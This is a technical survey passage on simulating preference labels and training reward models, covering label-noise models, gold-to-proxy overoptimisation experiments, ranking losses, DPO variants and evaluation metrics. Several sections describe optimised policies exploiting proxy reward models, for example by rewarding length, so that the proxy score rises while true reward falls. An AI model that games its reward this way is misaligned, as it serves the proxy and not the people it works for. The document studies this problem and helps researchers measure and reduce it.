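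Labels reversed at a fixed rate also don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose response A is better than B, B is better than C, and 25% of labels are reversed, so the better response wins 75% of the time in every pair. A reward gap of 1.1 between A and B, and the same gap between B and C, would match the rates for those two pairs, but the formula would then predict that A beats C 90% of the time, not 75%. No set of rewards fits all three pairs, although a reward model can still learn the right order.

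The error rate may matter more than how the noise is designed. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) compared three kinds of noise on two tasks and found no significant difference between them at the same error rate. Below an error rate of 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. The error rate can also determine which method performs better. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry training loss beat a simpler classification loss only when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong.

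### How the scale of the scores sets the noise

Noiseless labels and fixed reversals depend only on the order of the gold scores. Bradley-Terry noise also depends on their scale, which is arbitrary. If 90% of a pair's labels are correct, doubling the temperature reduces this to 75%, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out. In that paper's tests in a small grid world, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 made no difference to its method, but doubling it reduced performance.

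Aouad and colleagues used the raw gaps with no adjustable temperature, so the scale of their gold model's scores determined the error rate of 33.6%. If the scores for each prompt were roughly normal, doubling them would have cut the error rate to about 23%, and halving them would have raised it to about 41%.

Sun and colleagues give a formula for this relationship when scores are normally distributed. It depends only on s/τ, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the temperature, so careful annotators and varied responses improve the labels in the same way. However, the paper's worked figures don't match its formula. The paper lists 67.5% correct labels for s²/τ² = 1 and 72.5% for s²/τ² = 2, but the formula gives 72.5% and 77.8%. The calculation seems to have used half the correct variance for the difference between two responses' scores.

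As with whole rankings, it is safer to choose the error rate first and rescale the scores to match. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scales its true reward so that the average preference probability is 0.9. Sun and colleagues tried six noise settings and reported the resulting range of error rates, so readers can compare the labels with human ones.

The error rate also depends on how the experimenter chooses pairs. Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and built one dataset from the two middle-ranked responses and another from the best and worst. The middle-ranked pairs have much smaller score gaps, so they get more wrong labels at the same temperature. Random pairs had an average gap close to that of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary sampling may produce many hard comparisons.

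To widen the gaps, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts. They prove that this makes labels at least as accurate on average if the scores for each prompt have a symmetric distribution with one peak and accuracy rises with the gap at a decreasing rate. In their experiments, comparing across prompts led to better best-of-500 responses, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar.

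This result may depend on the simulation. If a gold model learned only from pairs of responses to the same prompt, adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change its training loss. Some of the score gap between responses to different prompts could therefore be arbitrary. The simulated annotators treat that gap as a real difference in quality, but people comparing a poem with a piece of code might not prefer the one with the higher score.

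### Overoptimisation in the original experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced the gold-to-proxy procedure to study overoptimisation. They used GPT-3 models throughout, and a 1.2B model generated most of the responses. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 responses, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. The gold score rose again when the proxy chose from even more responses. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve.

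To describe that curve, the researchers measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

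The coefficient a measures the initial benefit of optimisation, and b measures how quickly that benefit declines. Each of the two methods has its own values. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and a and b changed smoothly with proxy size.

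Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normal with mean 0. For a response with proxy score c, the expected gold reward is

c × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in gold reward. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues think falls in gold reward come mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Heavy optimisation then selects answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

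Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve the gold reward, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A 6B language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2B model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward attainable at a given divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings.

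### Label noise in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues used language-model judges instead of a gold reward model, so their labels have no known ground truth. But they also collected human labels, which let them check whether the simulation behaved like human labelling. They made 13 simulated annotators by giving different instructions to three OpenAI models. The simulator also reverses 25% of the labels at random.

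With human labels, performance rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The full simulator reproduced this pattern, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, performed better than best-of-1,024 with human labels but looked much worse with the GPT-4 labels.

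To find the cause of the overoptimisation, the researchers added the 13 annotators and the random label reversals separately, then tested the resulting reward models with best-of-n. Win rates eventually fell as n increased when labels were reversed, but kept rising without reversals, whether the labels came from one GPT-4 prompt or all 13 annotators. The reversals therefore caused most of the overoptimisation, although it was strongest when they were combined with the 13 annotators.

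Dubois and colleagues tried rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and chose 25% because it was the lowest that caused overoptimisation, not because it estimated how often people make mistakes. They measured variability as how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others. People scored 0.35, while the simulator scored 0.26 without reversals and 0.43 with them, so a lower rate would have matched people better on that measure.

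Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with noiseless labels, so label noise isn't always necessary for it. Their proxies had at most 3 billion parameters, and some were tiny, while AlpacaFarm's reward models started from a language model with 7 billion. Small proxies, scarce data and noisy labels all make a reward model less accurate, and any of them can probably lead to overoptimisation. An experiment with a strong proxy and clean labels may not reveal a problem that would appear with human annotators.

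### How the peak gain grows with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of more training data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, in which the best gold reward a proxy can deliver grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, about a third of them on coding, and sampled 600 responses to each from a separate 4B Qwen3 model. They split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. For each setting, they trained ten proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

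#### Where the square root of the logarithm comes from

The theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation s. Let C be the number of comparisons (the paper calls it M). The upper limit on the gain follows in four steps:

1. C comparisons involve at most 2C different responses. Any response outside the data has an expected reward equal to the average, so choosing one brings no expected gain.
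2. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected best reward among N = 2C responses, measured from the average.
3. For any positive t, exp(t × best reward) is at most the sum of exp(t × reward) over all N responses. Each term averages exp(t²s²/2), so the expected best reward is at most about (log N)/t + ts²/2.
4. This limit is lowest at t = √(2 log N)/s, where it equals s√(2 log N).

For example, the best of 1,000 standard normal rewards averages about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Sampling a thousand times as many responses adds only 1.7 standard deviations.

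The theory also allows for responses that aren't relevant to the current prompt. If a share p of responses is relevant and the KL divergence is at most K, the full limit is

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pC)))

If K is small, the model can't move far enough from its original responses to use everything in the data, while at large K the data are the limiting factor. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pC). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1 when n is large, so this means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

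With C comparisons, an annotator can simply compare every pair in a group of about √(2C) responses, which reveals their complete order. When all responses are relevant and K is large, choosing the best of this group gives a gain of about s√(log(2C)). This is the upper limit divided by √2, so the gain still grows as √log C.

Bradley-Terry noise doesn't change this growth. With this noise, the scheme ranks each response by its share of wins, and the errors average out as the group gets larger. But the theory predicts that the pattern will take more comparisons to appear.

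#### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues fitted curves of the form a + b × f(C) to the ten peak gains in each setting. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation when f(C) was √log C and 99.0% when it was log C, but only 80.3% when it was √C and 57.1% when it was C.

The two logarithmic curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is about 13,400. By then, a log C curve has made half of its total rise and a √log C curve has made 54%. A √C curve has made only 17%, so the experiment can easily rule it out.

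With noisy labels, log C fitted the 0.6B proxy slightly better than √log C, explaining 95.4% of the variation compared with 95.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With noiseless labels, √log C fitted the 1.7B and 4B proxies significantly better. There was no noisy experiment with the 4B proxy. The data therefore clearly show that returns diminish at a roughly logarithmic rate, but the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger proxies.

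The result also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which picks each of the 8,192 responses with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its proxy score. Tilting approximates what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if it worked perfectly. Aouad and colleagues leave training a language model and testing with human preferences to future work.

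The good fit is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. In the theory, the data are useful because they identify good responses that the model can later choose. In the experiment, all the test prompts were new, so the proxy had to generalise to responses outside its training data, which the parameter p represents only loosely. The gold rewards also weren't exactly normally distributed. For the four test prompts that the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

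Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement probably came from the greater variety of prompts. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might see the gains level off sooner.

### Is a gold model too similar to its proxies?

The main objection to these experiments is that a gold reward model is also a neural network and may make the same mistakes as its proxies. If both have learned from similar text to favour confident answers, optimising for confidence raises both scores, which counts as an improvement in the experiment, though a person might disagree. If so, the experiment would underestimate overoptimisation, because the gold model is easier for the proxy to imitate than people are.

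Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer because reward models' errors are correlated, and that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. In their experiment, the gold model, the proxies and the model writing the responses were all versions of GPT-3. AlpacaFarm provides some evidence that a shared origin matters, since its simulated annotators favoured responses written by their own underlying model.

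Using a different model family is a partial solution. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies, and the gold model was at least 17 times as large. This probably reduces the overlap without removing it, because models from different companies still learn from much of the same internet text. An experimenter can test for the problem by scoring the final responses with a second gold model from another family. If scores rise a lot under the first gold model but not under the second, the optimisation has probably exploited something specific to the first.

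Reward models do agree with people on clear cases. In their work on golden questions, Liu and colleagues compared a 27B reward model with human labels in six datasets. On the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, it matched the human choice more than 90% of the time in most datasets. This supports using Bradley-Terry noise, which rarely alters labels for pairs with large reward gaps. But these were ordinary pairs, and the gold model may be much less reliable on the unusual responses that best-of-n selects when n is large.

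The best reply is AlpacaFarm's comparison of whole training methods. Dubois and colleagues trained models on simulated labels and on human labels, ranked each group using the matching kind of annotator, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98 across 11 systems, where 1 means identical rankings. Five of these were existing models that didn't depend on the simulated training. For the other six, the correlation was 0.94, with one neighbouring pair swapped. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the simulated labels came from prompted language models instead of a gold reward model.

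The ranking of methods transferred from simulated to human labels better than the trained models or their settings did. A model trained with PPO on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated labels won 43% of human comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. That was no better than the 44% it would have won without preference training, while PPO with human labels reached 55%. The best KL penalty was 0.002 for simulated labels and 0.02 for human labels. Developers can use simulated labels to decide which methods to try, but they should retune the settings on human data.

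## Fitting a reward model to pairs or to whole rankings

Most experiments with a gold reward model train the proxy on separate pairs of responses. A simulated annotator can just as easily rank four or 16 responses at once, and the researcher must then decide how to train the proxy on the ranking.

### Two losses for one ranking

Rank breaking splits a ranking of n responses into its n(n − 1)/2 pairs and adds up their Bradley-Terry losses. The alternative is to treat the ranking as a single observation, whose loss is the negative logarithm of its Plackett-Luce probability.

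| Method | Terms | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | A over B: 0.313; B over C: 0.313; A over C: 0.127 | 0.753 |
| Whole list | A first of three: 0.408; B over C: 0.313 | 0.721 |

For the reverse ranking C, B, A, the losses would be 4.753 and 3.721.

Rank breaking adds the losses of the three pairs, which is equivalent to multiplying their win probabilities. The product is 0.471, while the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking is 0.486. The product is smaller because separate judgements can form a cycle, which a ranking can't contain. With these rewards, that happens 13% of the time.

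Both methods need only one score per response, so they take about the same compute, but they weight long rankings differently. With pairs, a ranking of 16 responses contributes 120 pairs and a ranking of four contributes six, so prompts with long rankings dominate training unless the developer averages the loss over each prompt's pairs. The list loss has 15 terms for the longer ranking and three for the shorter.

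### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

When an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, those two choices already imply the label for A and C. Treating that label as new evidence causes two problems.

The first problem is overfitting. In a ranking of 16, every response appears in 15 pairs. If a developer shuffles the pairs from all prompts together, a single pass over the data trains the network on each response 15 times, which gives it many chances to memorise the text. Putting all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch avoids this, because the network then reads each response once per pass. OpenAI did this for the same reason when training InstructGPT, an early model trained on human rankings. It's also safer to hold out whole prompts for testing. If A over B and B over C are in the training set and A over C is in the test set, the model can get the test pair right without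 having learned anything general.

The second problem is false confidence. Suppose all n responses are equally good. The number of others that one response beats in a random ranking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1, so its variance is (n² − 1)/12. If the pairs were independent coin flips, the variance would be (n − 1)/4. The true variance is larger by a factor of

(n + 1)/3

and the same factor applies to the estimated rewards. For four responses it is 1.7, and for 16 it is 5.7, so the 120 pairs are worth only about 21 independent ones. Standard errors that ignore this are too small by a factor of 2.4. Resampling whole rankings, instead of pairs, gives honest ones.

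The list loss accounts for the dependence if Plackett-Luce is the right model, but it doesn't stop overfitting either. With one ranking per prompt, a reward model can reduce both losses almost to zero by scoring the responses 20, 10 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0.

### How much the whole list helps

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two methods theoretically. They assumed that the rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Both methods then recover the true weights as the number of rankings grows, provided the data cover all the features. Their proven error bound is worse for the whole-ranking method by a factor that grows as n², but they attribute this to a loose proof. With enough data, the whole-ranking method has lower variance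 because it uses the exact probability of what the annotator reported.

The paper checked this with random three-dimensional features and 10 to 500 rankings. The list method had the smaller error as the data grew, and the gap was larger with nine responses than with four.

The expected size of the lead is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. To match the list method's precision, rank breaking needs more rankings by a factor of

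4(n + 1)(n − Hₙ) / (3n(n − 1)), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

That is 6% more for four responses, 14% more for nine and 19% more for 16, and the increase never exceeds a third. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the increase depends on which gap the researcher wants to estimate, but it is at most 9%. These differences are small for a developer who can sample more rankings for free.

Experiments with neural networks haven't clearly favoured either loss. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained simulated robot arms on three tasks, using rankings of three, four or five images that a vision-language model had ordered by progress on the task. They fitted the same kind of rankings with both losses. Averaged over the nine combinations of task and ranking length, the robots succeeded 52% of the time with the list loss and 54% with rank breaking. The largest difference in favour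 of the list loss, 26% against 7% for pressing a button with five images, was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. With only five runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Katkuri and colleagues also describe theoretical work by Lee, Yi and Oh, in which longer rankings make learning more efficient if the researcher chooses informative items to rank. Even in that work, rank breaking ran faster and did better in practice than the list loss on the same rankings.

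### Rare comparisons and strong preferences

Reward models can also overfit because some responses appear in too few comparisons, as *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) argues. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, raising its score always lowers the loss, so a fully trained reward model ranks it first.

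Their remedy is to replace every label, after each training pass, with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In the language model experiments, the prediction has a weight of 0.7, so a label of 1 and a predicted chance of 60% give a new label of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. With suitable step sizes, the score gap for a frequently compared pair gets close to the truth before its label changes much. For a rare pair, the label drifts towards 0.5 before the scores have moved. Training has to stop in time, because the paper's analysis of a single pair implies that the two scores would end up equal if the process ran forever.

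Zhu and colleagues tested the method with labels from a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. With the standard loss, proxy reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes. With smoothing, their loss on new comparisons kept falling. When language models were trained against the proxies, the gold reward eventually fell with the standard loss but kept rising with smoothing. The experiment used separate pairs, so it is weak evidence about correlated pairs from one ranking. Every response in a ranking also appears in the same number of pairs, which removes part of the imbalance that the method corrects.

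*ResponseRank* applies the Plackett-Luce formula to a ranking of comparisons instead of responses. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, so the program sorts one annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger score gaps. An artificial last item with a fixed value of 0 pushes every gap to be positive. If the gaps for two comparisons are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.721, the same as for a ranking of responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With only one comparison in the list, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

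In synthetic tests with known rewards and simulated response times, the method performed as well as the standard loss with 61% to 83% of the data. One test used a different model of human choice, in which evidence accumulates until the annotator decides, so the advantage didn't depend on a single formula for response times. A control with shuffled times confirmed that the gain came from the information in them. Anyone repeating this with a gold reward model has to simulate a noisy signal of strength, because the exact gap between gold scores would give the model the answer it is supposed to learn.

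### Losses based on Mallows-type models

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preferences. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), defines a response's reward from the language model itself:

reward = β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

where β is a positive constant. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, so training makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Two groups have replaced Bradley-Terry here with a Mallows-type model.

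Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, wanted the noise to vary between prompts, since people agree on the capital of Kentucky more than on how to get over a fear. One version of their loss multiplies the reward gap by −2 ln φ, with a separate dispersion φ for each prompt. At φ = 0.61 the multiplier is 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's. As φ approaches 1, the multiplier approaches 0 and the prompt has little influence. The other version treats the reward gap as a difference in rank, s, and uses the standard Mallows win probability for two responses that far apart:

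(s + 1)/(1 − φ^(s + 1)) − s/(1 − φ^s)

The dispersion φ is unknown for real prompts, so the method estimates it from how spread out the language model's next-word predictions are. The estimate tracked the true φ in a simulation with Mallows rankings. It is less convincing on real text, because the predictions can be spread across different wordings of an answer that everyone would agree on.

In a synthetic test with five options and 16 comparisons, the rank-based version reached a higher reward than DPO and kept some probability on several good options, while DPO tended to put all of it on one. With Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, GPT-4 preferred the two Mallows versions to DPO in 51% to 61% of cases, and the rates were highest on datasets unlike the training data. The gains were smaller with a stronger model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and raised its length-controlled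 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.6% with DPO to 43.1%, and from 50.0% with SimPO, a newer method, to 51.9%.

Tang and Feng, whose comparison of Plackett-Luce and Mallows-type training came up earlier, extended the idea to longer lists in October 2025. If the annotator names only a favourite, their loss adds up

1 / (1 + exp(reward of the favourite − reward of the other response))

over the other responses, and multiplies the total by −ln φ. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and φ = 0.5, the loss is 0.27 if the annotator picks A and 1.12 if the annotator picks C. The Plackett-Luce losses for the same choices are 0.41 and 2.41. If the rewards grow to 20, 10 and 0, picking C costs 20 under Plackett-Luce but never more than 1.39 under the Mallows-type loss. A few badly wrong labels therefore can't dominate the training, which may explain part of the method's success.

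The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with labels from a reward model. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Loss | Feedback per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | One pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
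| Mallows-type | One pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-type | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-type | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| Mallows-type | Full ranking of five | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

The best Mallows-type model beats DPO by 13 percentage points on the raw win rate but by less than one point after correcting for answer length, so most of its advantage seems to be linked to longer answers. With other language models, the length-controlled win rate rose from 23.3% to 29.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct but fell from 58.0% to 55.6% for Gemma-2-9B-it.

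Changing the loss mattered more than lengthening the list. Even on single pairs, the Mallows-type loss raised the raw win rate by more than eight points over DPO, while going from one pair to the top two of five added about four. Tang and Feng suggest that annotators find the lower places hard to order, so asking for them adds noise. That's plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it, because the full ranking did only two points worse than the top two and each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. Neither group trained a separate reward model, so someone would still have to test whether a Mallows-type loss recovers a known reward better.

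### Finding hidden groups

Rankings have one advantage over pairs that no amount of data can make up for. Suppose half of the annotators have Plackett-Luce rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have 0, 1 and 2. The labels for every pair then split 50/50, as they would if nobody had any preference. Whole rankings tell the two populations apart:

| | Two opposed groups | No preferences |
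| --- | --- | --- |
| Each pair | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| A, B and C in first place | 38%, 24%, 38% | 33% each |
| B in second place | 51% | 33% |

About 210 annotators would usually be enough to detect the difference if each names a favourite, or about 60 if each gives a full ranking.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove the general point. If each anonymous annotator labels one pair, even an infinite number of labels can't determine how tastes are distributed. If each picks a favourite from three responses, the full distribution of tastes becomes recoverable, by a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012. The result has several conditions:

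- Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and tastes differ only in the weights.
- Choices follow the Plackett-Luce formula, given those weights.
- The responses vary enough in their features, so a single set of three isn't sufficient.
- The number of annotators is unlimited.

The second condition is easy to overlook. A different noise distribution can leave every pair unchanged and still alter the full rankings, as the section on shared orders showed, so a researcher who assumes the wrong noise could find groups that don't exist. Forcing annotators to choose adds another ambiguity, because a person who sees no real difference must still pick one. Saravanan and colleagues argue that a better estimator can't separate these forced answers from real preferences when the labels are anonymous and binary.

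Knowing who gave each label also helps. In the example, an annotator who separately compares A with B and A with C prefers A both times with probability 0.34 if there are two groups, and 0.25 if nobody has a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues use this information to train a language model for each group. Their program estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, retrains every group's model on the labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeats.

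To find the groups, a researcher needs both a list loss and a reward model with several sets of rewards. A model with one score per response can't represent the groups, whichever loss the researcher uses.

### Which responses to keep

As n grows, a developer can keep all the pairs or only the most informative ones. A common shortcut is to train on only the best and worst responses. West-of-N, a 2024 method by Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, does this without new human labels by sampling n responses, scoring them with an existing reward model, and training on the highest- and lowest-scoring as a preference pair. Pace and colleagues reported that this helped about as much as adding a similar quantity of human preference data. Because the labels come from the existing model's scores, the method can also reinforce that model's mistakes.

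The main argument for extreme pairs is that their labels are more often correct, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues described earlier. When three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a simulated annotator ranks the worse response higher in 22% of all pairs, but in only 12% of pairs made from the first and last places in a ranking.

Keeping only the first and last places in each ranking distorts the scale of the rewards. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B 73% of the time under Plackett-Luce. But the selected data pairs A with B only when C ranks between them, and A wins 86% of those pairs. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the selected pairs perfectly has rewards of 3, 1.19 and 0. The order is still right, so best-of-n would choose the same response. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would push too hard towards A, because the penalty is weighed against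 rewards that are too large.

Tang and Feng found that DPO did worse with all the pairs implied by the top two of five than with a single pair, and its length-controlled win rate fell by eight points. The extra responses were not the problem, because the Plackett-Luce loss used the same top-two rankings and did much better than DPO with all the pairs. The theoretical advantage of a list loss is also far too small to explain the nine-point gap in raw win rate. Repeated training on the same responses, or settings that suited one loss better than another, are more likely causes.

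For short lists, a reasonable default is to keep every pair from a ranking in one batch when training the reward model. For lists of 16, a researcher could ask for only the top few places and use the list loss, which doesn't require the order of the rest.

### When the loss assumes the wrong model

With synthetic rankings, a researcher can generate data from one model and fit another, and some mismatches between the two hardly matter. For example, a Mallows model with φ = 0.5 can generate rankings of three responses, A, B and C. With unlimited data, rank breaking gives them rewards of 1.25, 0.62 and 0, and the Plackett-Luce list loss gives 1.22, 0.60 and 0. Both methods order the responses correctly, and they predict that A beats C 78% and 77% of the time, respectively, close to the true figure of 76%.

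Hidden groups cause more trouble. In the example with two opposed halves, rank breaking gives all three responses equal rewards. The list loss scores B 0.11 higher than A and C, and so predicts that B will be the most common first choice, at 36%, when it is actually the least common, at 24%. This happens because B rarely comes last, and a model with one score per response can only fit that by giving B a higher score. So the list loss is not always the safer choice when the model is wrong, even though it is more precise when the model is right.

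Rank breaking has its own bias when annotators have different preferences. The fitted model ranks responses by their total wins (the Borda count) instead of by the population's average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that DPO does the same. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same fault in the standard way of combining feedback, which gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

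Fitting both losses to the same rankings is an easy way to test Plackett-Luce. If Plackett-Luce is right, the two fits converge to the same rewards, so a difference larger than sampling error means it is wrong. The test requires many rankings of the same responses, or a reward model simple enough to pool rankings across prompts. It doesn't reveal why Plackett-Luce fails, since hidden groups and an unusual noise distribution can both make the fits differ.

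## Testing a reward model against a known reward

After training a proxy on synthetic labels, researchers can compare its scores directly with the true rewards. They usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly. This is easy to compute, but two proxies with the same accuracy can give very different results when used to choose responses or train a language model.

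### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Proxy X ranks them B, A, C, D, which swaps the top two, and proxy Y ranks them A, B, D, C, which swaps the bottom two.

| Measure | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Picks the best of four | No | Yes |
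| Regret in best-of-four | 1 | 0 |

Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties it is accuracy on another scale. Spearman's correlation compares the positions in the two lists. Neither correlation depends on whether a swap is at the top or the bottom of the list. Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead. Here X picks B, for a regret of 1, while Y picks A, for a regret of 0.

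When the proxies choose between two of the four responses, both average a true reward of 2.17 over all possible pairs. With three responses, X averages 2.25 and Y averages 2.75, the highest possible. With all four, Y gets 3, but X drops to 2 because B is now always available.

Regret in raw units depends on the arbitrary scale of the gold scores. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) therefore divide the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the true reward with the same settings. They call this the normalised drop ratio, but "share of the gain kept" is a clearer name because higher is better. In the example, an average response has a reward of 1.5. The largest possible gain over that average in best-of-four is also 1.5, of which X keeps 0.5, or 33%, and Y keeps 100%.

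In one simple case, accuracy is enough to predict this share. If true rewards are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, then for every n

share of the gain kept = sin(180° × (accuracy − 1/2))

The sine equals the correlation between the proxy's scores and the true rewards. By the earlier formula for a proxy with random errors, it is also the fraction of the gain that remains when choosing by the proxy instead of the true reward. An accuracy of 70% therefore keeps 59% of the gain, 80% keeps 81%, and 90% keeps 95%. Wen and colleagues derive a closely related curve from the same assumptions, but several of their reward models fell far from it. Real proxies make systematic mistakes, which can cluster among the highest scores.

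### Picking the best gets harder as n grows

A proxy that guesses at random picks the best of n responses with probability 1/n. This is 50% for two responses, 25% for four and 6% for 16, so a score of 40% is worse than guessing with two responses but far better than guessing with 16. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four responses per prompt for most of its benchmark, partly because the lower chance level leaves more room between guessing and a good score.

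Scores at different values of n aren't comparable, even after correcting for chance. Suppose a proxy's rankings follow a Mallows distribution centered on the true order, with a pairwise accuracy of 75% at every length.

| Responses | Chance of guessing the best | Proxy picks the best | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 57% | 42% |
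| 16 | 6% | 26% | 21% |

The proxy seems to get worse with more responses, with or without a correction for chance. If the researcher instead divides its success rate by the chance level, the proxy seems to improve, from 1.5 times chance to about four times. The share of the gain kept is easier to compare, because random choice always keeps 0% on average and perfect choice keeps 100%. This measure also gives partial credit for picking the second-best response.

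### The ceiling set by noisy test labels

Wrong test labels lower the score of even a perfect reward model, to 66.4% at the 33.6% error rate in the noisy experiment by Aouad and colleagues. More generally, if a share e of the labels is wrong and the errors are unrelated to the proxy's own mistakes,

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

At e = 33.6%, a proxy with a true accuracy of 90% scores 63.1%, only 3.3 points below a perfect proxy. Noise therefore lowers proxies' scores and shrinks the differences between them. With 1,000 test pairs, measured accuracy has a sampling error of about three points either way, which corresponds to nine points of true accuracy.

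The formula can be badly wrong when close pairs get more wrong labels, as they do under Bradley-Terry noise. Suppose the better response wins 52% of the time in half of the test pairs and 90% of the time in the other half. The ceiling is then 71%. A proxy that orders every clear pair correctly but guesses on the close ones has a true accuracy of 75% and scores 70% against the noisy labels. Solving the formula for true accuracy would give 98%. The proxy's mistakes barely lower its score because they are all on close pairs, where the labels are almost random.

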